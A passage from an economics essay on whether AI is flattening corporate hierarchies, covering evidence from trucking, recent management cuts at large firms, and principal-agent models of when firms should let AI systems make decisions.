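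The surveys covered only the top of each firm, so they cannot show what happened to a payables clerk. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, goes further than Wulf and rejects the popular belief that information technology has made hierarchy obsolete. Technology changes the cost of both managing people inside the firm and dealing with outsiders, so its net effect on firms' size and shape is ambiguous.

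*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) sorts the employees of French manufacturing firms into layers by occupation. Firms that grew a lot added layers and paid lower average wages in every layer they already had, while firms that grew a little without reorganising paid higher ones. The theory of knowledge hierarchies predicts this if wages reflect knowledge, because a new layer of experts lets everyone below know less. This suggests that a firm that removes a layer needs more knowledgeable people in the layers that remain. If it keeps the same staff with the same training, some problems will not reach anyone who can solve them.

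### How truck computers moved decisions to the firm

Trucking offers the clearest evidence on all three functions, because technology there changed what firms could check. Some American truck drivers own their trucks (owner-operators), and others drive company trucks. Engines last longest at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast and take a longer break. In the 1980s the company usually knew only whether the load had arrived on time. Owner-operators still had a good reason to drive carefully, because they paid for the wear.

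Ownership also determined who could decide where the truck went next. Under the industry's convention of "no forced dispatch", an owner-operator could refuse a load. Companies wanted trucks to carry something on the way back, and often arranged it only when the truck was nearly at its destination, so a driver who could refuse had a strong bargaining position. A company that owned the truck avoided this bargaining but had to accept careless driving it couldn't see.

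Around 1990, firms began to install on-board computers in trucks. Trip recorders, the simpler kind, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and fuel use. A more expensive kind also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher, who assigns the loads, and let the driver and dispatcher exchange short messages. Baker and Hubbard (2004) predicted in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that once firms could check how an employee drove, they would have less reason to let drivers own their trucks. They expected the effect to be largest on long hauls, where drivers had the most freedom to speed up and rest.

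The data come from two US government surveys, which covered 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. Owner-operators drove 14.6% of the trucks in the first survey and 10.1% in the second. On hauls of more than 200 miles, their share fell from 21.1% to 13.9%. By 1992, about 35% of company-driven trucks on the longest routes had a computer, compared with 10% of owner-operated trucks on those routes.

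These totals do not prove that the computers caused the change. Companies gain more from monitoring than owner-operators do, so they would have bought more computers even if ownership had stayed the same. Baker and Hubbard therefore tracked changes within narrow types of truck, such as California-based refrigerated vans carrying food long distances. Owner-operators' share fell most in the types where computers spread furthest, particularly on long hauls.

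In another test, trucks with computers used less fuel, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-operators, who had always paid for the fuel their bad driving wasted. But computers can't account for the whole decline in owner-operators' share of hauls. Their share of hauls under 50 miles also fell, from 8.4% to 4.5%, even though few trucks on those routes had a computer.

An owner-operator chose his loads, controlled his driving and paid for damage to his truck. When a company driver with a trip-recording computer replaced him, the company assigned the loads and read the trip data. The driver had less authority than the owner-operator and answered to the company for what the computer recorded, but the company paid for a worn engine.

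The effect also depended on which features of the computer a firm relied on. A companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003), looked at whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that monitored drivers pushed hauls towards companies' own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers coordinate pushed them towards hired carriers.

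### What carries over to AI

AI lowers both the cost of training and the cost of asking a manager, which Bloom and colleagues tried to separate, because clerks can put questions to it and managers can have it draft their replies. In the invoice example, suppose AI halves the cost of training to $1 and the cost of a question to $10. Training is still worthwhile for problems that come up at least once every ten days, as it was before. The clerk decides the same things and asks the same questions, but each question takes half as long, so the manager can support twice as many clerks.

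AI will rarely make finding knowledge and communicating easier by the same amount, and whether decisions move up or down the firm will depend on which becomes easier by more. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could therefore hide large changes. Bloom and colleagues saw this with ordinary computers, which make both easier. Plant managers' autonomy was significantly related to ERP and to intranets, but not to the number of computers per employee.

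The trucking evidence applies where a firm uses AI to monitor people. If software can read every clerk's files and flag unusual ones, the firm has less reason to rely on clerks' care and may take back decisions it used to leave to them. The evidence is a weaker guide to supervising AI agents. A trip recorder was useful because the company already knew what good driving looked like, and speed and fuel use measured it well. A firm can log every step an invoice agent takes, but the log of the $8,400 payment would show a completed match with no discrepancy.

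Older tools also made missing information easier to notice. If nobody has entered a purchase order, an ERP system shows a blank, so the clerk knows he has to ask. A generative model may produce a plausible order number instead. Older software could still be wrong, with terrible consequences. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using figures from an accounting system that later proved faulty. But the manager who used ERP to find a new filter supplier looked at the records and made the choice herself, so she could explain it afterwards and notice if something looked odd. A clerk who follows advice on a subject he has never learned can't explain the choice or notice when something looks odd.

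Repeating the 2006 interviews today could therefore mislead. If a plant manager approved whatever an AI system recommended on hiring and new products, and headquarters never intervened, the interviewer would give her a five, the score for complete power. The scale covers only how power is divided between headquarters and the plant manager, so it has no score for decisions that neither of them made.

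## Are firms getting flatter now, and is AI the cause?

Since 2023 many large companies have announced that they are removing managers, and several have credited AI. The announcements show the reasons executives choose to give. Surveys and payroll records can show whether hierarchies are becoming flatter, but rarely why. To find out whether AI is the cause, researchers have to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that did not. Most of those comparisons use data from before firms had AI agents.

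### What companies say about their cuts

In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% within about six months, to reduce layers and bureaucracy. In October 2025 Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs. Bara's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility* uses the cuts as a prime example of AI eliminating managers' coordinating work. But a few days after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the reason was culture and that AI was not really driving the cuts yet. In June, though, he had told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

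Block, a payments company, gave AI much more of the credit. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs and said that AI tools let smaller teams do more. In an essay that spring, Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha argued that layers of managers exist largely to pass information around, which AI can now do. Meyer (2026), in *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*, counts Block among the firms seeing results from redesigning themselves around AI. But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so even after the cuts it was about 50% larger than before the pandemic.

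Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, cut about 20% of its workforce while reporting record revenue. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of the people who left were "measurers", meaning middle managers and staff in finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. Many of these people check other people's work. An internal auditor might find the $8,400 overpayment in the spring, for example, so such cuts can remove checks that do not appear on a chart of management layers.

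Meta began flattening before AI could do much of a manager's job. In 2023, which Mark Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency", the company asked many managers and directors to either take jobs without subordinates or leave. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) describes a second round in May 2026, when Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce and disproportionately managers. Meta argued that flatter teams would make better decisions and help offset the cost of its AI investments.

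Meta also moved about 7,000 employees, some of them former managers, into a new division called Applied AI. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the division had 50 employees for each manager. A manager who spent a 40-hour week only talking to subordinates would have 48 minutes for each of them. By September Meta was asking some of the division's staff whether they would like to manage again. The offer was voluntary, and the account comes from four people who spoke to Business Insider, so the change may be small. But the offer suggests that one manager for 50 people was too few, even in a division full of AI specialists.

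Bayer, the German drug and agriculture company, removed much of its management for reasons other than AI. Bill Anderson, who became chief executive in 2023, wanted to move 95% of decisions from managers to the people doing the work, in teams that set their own goals for 90 days at a time. The company also had heavy debts and thousands of lawsuits over a weedkiller, and it planned to save €2 billion a year. By mid-2025 it had cut about 12,000 jobs, many of them in management. A firm that removes managers while adopting AI might therefore have removed them without it.

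### Counting managers

Goldman reports that in a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. The share of firms that did so is probably lower, because large firms have more layers to trim and employ more of the potential respondents. Goldman concludes that flattening is still far from mainstream and that the biggest changes are at companies that were already advanced in technology.

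Estimates of managers' span of control vary a lot. Lichtenberg's article puts the average American manager at 12 direct reports, well above the level when the polling company Gallup began tracking it in 2013, though the article credits both Gallup and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. SHRM, the human resources professional body, reported in September 2025 that the median number of employees per manager had risen from five in 2017 to about 15. Gusto, which runs payroll for small businesses, found nearly six individual contributors per manager among about 8,500 of its customers in 2025, up from just over three in 2019.

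Gusto's figure is lower because small businesses have small teams. The median of 15 is harder to reconcile with the average of 12, because a few very large teams normally pull the average above the median. For example, if nine managers have six subordinates each and a tenth has 66, the median is 6 and the average is 12. The sources are probably counting different things, and their agreement that spans are rising is more informative than any of the numbers.

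Average team size can also rise without the typical manager becoming much busier. In 2025 Google said it had removed 35% of the managers who led teams of fewer than three people. Suppose a firm has ten managers with ten subordinates each and ten more with two each, an average of six. If the ten managers of small teams become individual contributors and join the larger teams along with their subordinates, the average rises to 13, but each remaining manager has only three more subordinates than before.

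The timing of these changes does not point clearly to AI. Gusto's comparison starts in 2019. Bara cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks job profiles, showing that advertisements for middle managers fell 42% from a peak in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meyer notes that the research firm Gartner predicted in late 2024 that by the end of 2026 one organisation in five would use AI to flatten its structure and would cut more than half of its middle management posts. The surveys and payroll figures do not show whether this has happened, because they do not record which firms used AI to replace managers.

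### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, used résumés and job ads to follow US public companies from 2010 to 2018. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills, and left out technology companies because they probably make AI rather than use it. In firms that increased this share by one standard deviation, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6%, while the share of middle managers fell by 0.8% and that of senior managers by 0.7%.

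These figures nearly cancel out, which suggests that they are percentage points of the workforce. If so, a firm with 1,000 employees would have about eight fewer middle managers and seven fewer senior ones than a similar firm of the same size that had not invested in AI. Firms that invested in AI also tended to grow, so they may have hired more junior workers without dismissing anyone. The "junior" group includes specialists who manage nobody, however experienced they are. Babina and colleagues also found that workforces became more educated, which fits the idea that workers who know more need less help from managers.

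Companies do not publish full organisation charts, so *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) infers the layers in firms from the careers on millions of online résumés. If people often move from one job to another within a firm but rarely move back, the second job is probably senior to the first. If people move in both directions, the two jobs are probably in the same layer. Ewens and Giroud then tested whether firms lost layers between 2016 and 2023 as AI jobs made up a larger share of their job advertisements.

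Among the 1,491 firms in this test, the number of layers fell only slightly as the share of AI jobs rose. A rise of one percentage point in that share went with about 0.6% fewer layers. By this estimate, a firm with ten layers would need a rise of about 17 percentage points to lose one. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and Ewens and Giroud describe their tests as under-powered, partly because the number of layers in a firm changes little from year to year. The average number of layers also depends on how they measure it. It is ten in their October 2025 draft and six in a later summary covering more firms and employees, though firms still flatten after adopting AI.

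*Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) used a mandatory survey to track firms in Italy from 2014 to 2021. It compared firms that invested in new information technology, such as connected devices, data analytics, cloud computing and augmented reality, with similar firms that did not. Instead of getting flatter, the investing firms added layers, mostly in management and middle management, and their average span of control narrowed. Robots widened spans, but only in firms that also invested in the information technology.

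Pieri and colleagues explain the added layers with the theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which easier communication can make specialised managers more worthwhile. They add that everyone has to learn the new tools, which leaves supervisors less time for large teams. The information technology they studied is not AI as such, so their results do not contradict Ewens and Giroud. But the results suggest that buying more advanced technology does not necessarily reduce a firm's need for managers.

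None of these comparisons is an experiment. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, created a natural experiment when it gave developers on highly ranked open-source projects free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared developers who had free access with others who did not, following 187,000 developers from the year before Copilot's launch until two years after it. According to MIT Sloan, those with access reduced their project management activities by 24.9%. They did more coding, and more of it alone.

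This is the best evidence that AI itself reduces coordinating work, but it doesn't show that firms need fewer managers. Open-source developers are mostly volunteers who can drop a chore whenever they like. Project management on GitHub also includes handling bug reports and other people's contributions, and some of that is checking. It may have fallen because developers needed each other less once Copilot answered their questions, or because writing code became more attractive than looking after the project. A firm could safely cut managers in the first case, but in the second, cutting them would leave necessary work undone.

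AI may also flatten the economy by helping small firms to stay small. Human Resources Director's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* describes research by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning on nearly 2,900 start-ups, later extended to tens of thousands of venture-backed companies. Firms built around AI employed roughly 25% fewer workers than their peers and had comparable or higher valuations. Having fewer workers does not necessarily mean having fewer layers of management. If each manager has eight subordinates, firms with 75 and 100 front-line workers both need three levels of managers.

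### Fewer beginners

Generative AI seems to be changing the bottom of the hierarchy faster than the middle. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) study the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. The paper's first version, from August 2025, reported that junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms from 2023, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a similar pattern that month in ADP payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

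This looks like the opposite of what Babina and colleagues found, but they studied a different technology. A firm that hired machine-learning specialists in 2015 could predict demand better or detect more fraud, but it still needed people for routine work. Generative AI can write the first draft or simple program that a firm used to give to a beginner. The firms that adopted AI early may also have been those that hired too many young people in 2021, in which case some of the decline would have happened without AI.

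If firms hire fewer beginners now, fewer people may be able to check AI later. The payables manager knows what a mismatched purchase order looks like because she once matched invoices herself. The model of Xu and colleagues assumes that a firm can hire people who can check the AI's work. If most firms stop training clerks, there will be fewer such people to hire, and no single firm has much reason to train staff a competitor may recruit. A firm that cuts junior hiring in 2026 would not notice the shortage until its experienced staff began to leave.

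### Other reasons to remove managers

Firms hired heavily in the pandemic, and growth creates management. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies, which faced a surge in demand, had about 4% more layers relative to other firms after the pandemic began, and that hiring alone did not explain the increase. When demand slows, some of these layers would probably disappear even without AI. Meta had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022. Tronco puts the number at 75,472 in mid-2026, which still includes the 8,000 people affected by the May cuts. Without them, Meta would have about 50% more staff than in 2019.

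Competition also matters. Ewens and Giroud report in the later version of their paper that firms facing greater threats in their product markets have flatter hierarchies, which fits Guadalupe and Wulf's findings on the opening of trade in the 1990s. Executives under pressure to cut costs have good reason to credit AI for the cuts, because investors may prefer a story about new technology to an admission that the firm hired too many people.

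Firms can also cut managers to pay for data centres, even if AI does none of the managers' work. Meta gave the cost of AI as one of its reasons for cutting 8,000 jobs. The layoffs may reassure shareholders about costs, but they cannot pay for much of the investment. If each job cost $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, compared with Meta's capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025.

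Which of these explanations is right matters a good deal for accountability. If AI now does a manager's work, it has at least replaced her, but if the firm cut her job to save money, her checking either stops or falls to somebody who is already busy.

### How much is due to AI, and where the decisions went

AI probably explains little of the flattening before 2024. Studies have found that AI investment reduces the share of middle managers by about one percentage point, or the number of layers by a few hundredths, while surveys and payroll figures suggest that spans of control have risen by half or more. Gulati and colleagues found an effect of similar size for collaboration software. But AI agents have become much more capable since the period these studies cover, so AI's share could be larger now. The evidence for a larger share comes mainly from the executives who made the cuts.

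A rough calculation suggests that AI could explain only limited growth in managers' teams by taking over meetings alone. The head of a training company told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. If software took over all those meetings and the rest of the manager's work grew in proportion to her team, she could supervise 50% more people, such as 12 instead of eight. Going from five to 15 would require AI to do much of her other work too, or her to do less for each person.

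None of the studies that compare adopters with other firms measured who makes decisions, so any claim about which way authority has moved is still an inference. Bayer set out to move decisions down, and the GitHub developers who worked more independently with Copilot presumably made more choices themselves. Better information at the top could move decisions up instead. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that thanks to AI "CEOs know things as fast as anyone in the team". If so, chief executives may keep more decisions for themselves, much as head offices with intranets did in the study by Bloom and colleagues.

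Software seems to be making some decisions that employees used to make. Fortune (2025) describes a healthcare company that replaced a team of ten software engineers with three people who oversee AI agents. The three have formal authority over all the code, but the agents settle many details that the ten engineers once decided. A manager in Applied AI at Meta would have had at most 48 minutes a week for each subordinate, so she would also have had to leave most decisions to her engineers and whatever AI tools they used.

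Meta may also have used software to help choose whom to lay off. Tronco reports that 26 Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over the May layoffs, alleging that it used internal AI systems and activity-monitoring data in a way that disproportionately targeted people on medical, parental or family leave. If they are right, some of the managers who would normally have had to justify such choices were also laid off.

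## When should a firm let an AI system decide?

A payables manager with 36 seconds for each invoice leaves most decisions to the AI agent, even if nobody chose that arrangement. Her firm could give her more time, or it could stop requiring her signature and let the agent release payments itself. Long before AI agents existed, economists studied when a boss should leave a decision to a subordinate who knows more than she does but has slightly different goals. Some of their answers change when the subordinate is software, and most cover only the firm's own gains and losses.

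### Why a boss might choose to know less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. Suppose the payables manager asks a clerk to recommend a new packaging supplier. The suppliers look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than keeping the current one. The firm gains B if it gets the supplier that is best for it, and the clerk gains b if it gets his favourite, perhaps one whose invoices make his job easier.

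The firm's and the clerk's interests partly agree. If the clerk's favourite supplier wins, the firm gains αB on average, and if the firm's best supplier wins, the clerk gains βb on average. In the simplest case, α and β are both the probability that the same supplier is best for both.

The clerk learns what every supplier is worth with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The manager does so with probability E. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at an increasing cost to themselves. If the manager is informed, she picks the firm's best supplier. If only the clerk is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing, so he has real authority. If neither is informed, the firm keeps its current supplier. Their expected payoffs are therefore

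manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

clerk: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his effort.

The clerk's work matters only if the manager has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so a little more e is worth (1 − E)b to him. He works until the extra cost equals that amount, so he does less when she investigates more. The manager gets B instead of eαB if she is informed, so a little more E is worth (1 − αe)B to her. She investigates less if he works hard and shares her interests.

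This reasoning applies to initiative, the effort to find out something nobody knows yet. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, such as embezzlement. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better, as it did with truck drivers whose on-board computers recorded their speed.

The manager might do better if she could promise not to interfere, but the clerk would not believe her, because she would overrule him whenever she found a better supplier. She could give him the formal right to decide, but she would then have to accept his bad choices too. Or she could take on so many subordinates that she has little time to investigate suppliers.

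An example shows why it can help for the manager to be busy. Suppose B is 1, α is 0.9 and b is 0.8. The manager's cost is half the square of her total effort across all her clerks, and each clerk's cost is half the square of his own effort. With two clerks, she becomes informed about each project 22% of the time, and the clerk responsible for it does so 63% of the time. With ten clerks, she becomes informed only 3% of the time, and the clerk 78%. The average gain from each project rises from 0.66 to 0.71, although she investigates each one far less.

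Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best span of control always overloads the boss, meaning that one more subordinate would lose the firm money if everyone's effort stayed the same. They add that a boss could not achieve the same thing by promising to work less, since nothing would hold her to it. Bayer could use this argument to justify removing managers to give lower-level employees more decisions.

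### A subordinate that needs no encouragement

The chance of being overruled gives an AI agent no reason to investigate less. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that developers can, at least in principle, design AI agents that do not shirk. But developers cannot specify an agent's objectives completely, just as a contract cannot cover every situation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the AI's capability fixes e, the probability that the agent becomes informed, and the uncertainty is about α, how well the agent's preferred choice serves the firm.

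Suppose AI agents replace the clerks and find an answer 63% of the time however closely the manager watches them. If she then manages ten agents instead of two, the average gain from each project falls from 0.66 to 0.58. The firm may still want more AI agents because they are cheap, but overloading the manager no longer improves their work.

She will also check less as the AI improves. With one AI agent and the same cost of effort, E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe. Keep α at 0.9 and let the AI become more capable:

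| | AI finds an answer 50% of the time | AI finds an answer 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Manager is informed and decides | 55% | 14.5% |
| Manager approves the AI's choice | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| – of which the choice is worthless to the firm | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Neither finds an answer | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Firm's payoff after the cost of her effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

She has the same formal authority in both columns but loses most of her real authority with the more capable AI. The firm is much better off with it, so she is right to investigate less. But she approves a worthless choice more than three times as often, and she will have to explain each one.

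These figures assume that the manager and the AI investigate at the same time. Invoices usually reach a manager with a recommendation attached, which fits another version of Aghion and Tirole's model better. If she investigates only after seeing a recommendation, she chooses E = 1 − α, so her effort depends on how often the AI's answer suits the firm (α) and no longer on how often the AI finds an answer. If nine in ten recommendations are right, she catches a tenth of the wrong ones. If 99 in 100 are right, she catches only one in 100 of the wrong ones. Far fewer errors get through in total in the second case, but she misses nearly all the errors the AI makes.

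The firm could also drop her signature. With a human subordinate this can raise the firm's payoff, because he works harder if nobody can overrule him. In the version with a fixed e it never does, because the extra authority doesn't give the AI more initiative. But the gain from her right to overrule shrinks from 0.026 in the table's first column to 0.009, or about 1% of the firm's payoff, in the second. A firm therefore has a reason to keep a human signature on an AI's decisions even if the signature barely improves them. The model leaves out how signing affects the person who signs.

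*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models who should set a firm's strategy. It similarly argues that AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest, because people who already believe the analysis will follow it no matter who has the right to decide.

### When a wrong decision costs money

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a subordinate who has found nothing admits it, and a choice that does not suit the principal still never loses her money. An AI agent can be confidently wrong, and the $8,400 payment lost the firm $3,600. Both points can be added to the version with an AI subordinate by treating α as the probability that its answer is right for the firm, and letting a wrong answer cost L. The manager then chooses

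E = 1 − e[α − (1 − α)L].

Suppose a wrong answer loses five times what a right one gains. With α at 0.9 and e at 0.95, she investigates successfully 62% of the time, compared with 14.5% if errors caused no loss. The 62% figure holds only if the whole loss falls on her, or on a firm whose interests she fully shares. If four fifths of the loss falls on a supplier or customer who cannot recover it, she counts only the remaining fifth (L = 1), and the figure drops to 24%. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but outsiders suffer more errors in the second because she has less reason to investigate when they bear most of the loss.

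If the manager takes the blame for each bad payment but gets no credit for invoices paid quickly, she will want to check far more invoices than the firm would like. The firm will probably respond by setting her a target for how many she clears.

Aghion and Tirole describe the traditional legal argument that a principal who can intervene should be responsible for harm if the subordinate can't afford to pay for it. They also report a growing view among legal specialists in the 1990s that liability should reflect real authority too. On that view, directors, parent companies and creditors should be more liable if they deal with fewer activities or subordinates, because they can control each one better. By that reasoning, a firm that gave its manager ten times as many invoices would weaken the case for blaming her.

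### Holding back a good AI to keep people attentive

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, move the AI to the principal's side of the same model. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E, without effort, and otherwise finds nothing. A person also investigates and becomes informed with probability e. The firm chooses which of them makes the final decision, and the other can only recommend.

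If the person decides, he follows the AI only when he has found nothing himself, so a little more effort is worth (1 − Eβ)b to him. If the AI decides, his work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so a little more effort is worth (1 − E)b. He therefore works harder when he has the authority, but in both cases he works less as the AI improves. The table uses α = 0.9 and b = 0.8 from the earlier example of the clerk, and sets β = 0.5.

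| How often the AI finds the best option | Person's e if he decides | Person's e if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if he decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

An AI that finds the best option 20% of the time is worse than no AI, because the person's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. An AI that succeeds 50% of the time helps if the person keeps the final say. The firm should give the AI authority only once it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but the AI should always decide if E is at least as high as α.

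Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than it could have, because people pay more attention when they can't count on the AI. The firm may even want an "antagonistic AI", whose choices its staff dislike, so that they work harder to find an alternative.

There is some evidence that people do relax. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

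Holding the person responsible when nobody finds a good option does little to raise his effort in this model if the AI is good. Suppose the AI has authority and succeeds 95% of the time, and the firm adds a penalty as large as the person's benefit b whenever nobody finds a good option. His effort rises from 0.04 to just 0.08, because the penalty can apply only in the 5% of cases where the AI fails. An AI that made confident mistakes would give him more reason to stay alert, as long as he could recognise them.

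### Automation that moves decisions to the top

In the cases so far, the manager loses authority to the AI, but automation can also move her authority to her boss. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) uses the example of a Ford executive who must decide how far to favour electric cars over petrol ones. The executive does not know how much the market has changed. The head of the electric division does, but he would favour his own division too much because he cares more about it.

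The market for petrol cars is stable, while the change in the electric market, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The executive picks a number d, where 0 means the firm carries on as before. The electric division has high productivity with probability 1 − (θ − d)² and the petrol division with probability 1 − d². So a choice that suits one division usually hurts the other.

In this model, automated tasks produce the same output whether the division's productivity is high or low. If the firm automates much of electric-car production, a poor decision does less damage there, and the executive has less need to know how productive the division is. She can then decide without the division head, even though the firm has automated only routine tasks and none of the division head's work.

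Suppose a division manager gives the other division's profits 40% of the weight he gives his own. Losses here are in units of the gap between what an unautomated division earns with high and with low productivity. Without automation, the firm's average loss from imperfect choices is 0.197 if the manager decides and 0.208 if the executive does, so she should delegate. If the firm can automate 80% of one division's tasks, and chooses the better division to automate under each arrangement, the losses fall to 0.059 and 0.058. The executive should then decide herself, though the difference is tiny.

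Dogan and colleagues also find that as automation increases, the division head gives the executive less useful information, and the firm relies less on bonuses to align his interests with its own. The firm in their model cares only about total profit. In a real firm, the division head might still have to explain his division's results, even though the executive had made the main decision without information that the division head held.

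This mechanism differs from the one in trucking, where computers let firms see what drivers were doing. Here the executive has less to lose from what she doesn't know about the division, even though she learns nothing new about it.

### Who should go last

Many decisions pass through several people or systems, and each can correct earlier mistakes or add new ones. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, concludes that the final say should go to whichever person or system corrects errors best relative to how many new ones it introduces.

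Suppose a clerk and an AI system check the same 1,000 invoices in turn, and 200 of them contain a mistake. The clerk corrects 50% of the wrong invoices but spoils 5% of the correct ones, while the AI corrects 40% and spoils 1%. The ratio of these two rates is 10 for the clerk and 40 for the AI. If the clerk goes first, he corrects 100 invoices and spoils 40, which leaves 140 wrong. The AI then corrects 56 and spoils about nine, leaving 93 wrong. If the AI goes first, it leaves 128 wrong and the clerk then leaves 108, mainly because nobody checks the 44 invoices he spoils.

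The clerk should go first, even though the clerk corrects more mistakes than the AI. *Optimal Integration* similarly finds that the last decision maker need not be the one that reduces errors most, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones. According to Zhong, generative AI is more likely to be the right choice to decide last, although it may invent information.

Firms usually put a person last so that somebody has approved the final result, but here that leads to 15 more wrong invoices in every 1,000 than putting the AI last. If the AI goes last, however, the clerk may have to answer for an invoice that was correct when he passed it on.

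The count also treats every mistake as equally bad. The clerk's mistakes might be wrong cost codes, which the firm can fix for free, while the AI's might include payments to the wrong company. The clerk would catch half of the mistakes the AI introduces, so he should go last in this example if each of those costs more than about four times as much as any other mistake. A firm that wants to use Zhong's ratio therefore needs to know how many errors there are, what they cost and whom they hurt.

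### When people and AI divide the work

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of sharing decisions between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using statements with known answers so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

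In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's assessment. The researchers used the results to predict which arrangements would work best and tested five of them on a new group of 2,000 people. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a $20 prize, with better odds for more accurate assessments.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
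| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |

The figure for AI alone is calculated from its assessments. In the fifth arrangement tested, people saw only one of three signals, in effect "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true". They did about as well as when they saw the exact probability.

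The best arrangement let the AI decide whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, and left the cases in between to people. When the AI's assessment was 50%, it could do no better than chance, but people who saw the assessment got 62% right. Showing people the assessment in the in-between cases added almost nothing, and the 0.2-point difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The best arrangement needed less than half as much human time per statement as showing people the AI's view on everything.

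People did worse than the AI when it was confident because they gave too much weight to their own opinion. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, much as Athey and colleagues would expect. The reduced effort did little harm here, and withholding the AI's assessment would not have helped.

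Professionals can also fail to benefit from an AI's predictions, but for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The fact-checkers, by contrast, gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but trusted themselves too much.

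Different working conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the model in which a manager approves almost everything. The fact-checkers spent about 47 seconds on each statement in the first stage, could take longer, and earned money for being right. The payables manager has 36 seconds for each decision and a queue of others waiting. Someone with time and an incentive to be right may overrule the AI when it is correct, while someone with neither may approve its mistakes. A firm could easily have both problems in different departments.

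The rule that worked best resembles a knowledge hierarchy, in which the AI decides the cases it can and escalates the rest. It relies on accurate probabilities, and the researchers could adjust theirs because they had nearly 42,000 statements with known answers. Many firms lack such a record, especially for decisions whose results take years to appear. The AI agent that matched the $8,400 invoice to the wrong order would have been confident, so under this rule it would have paid the invoice without asking anyone.

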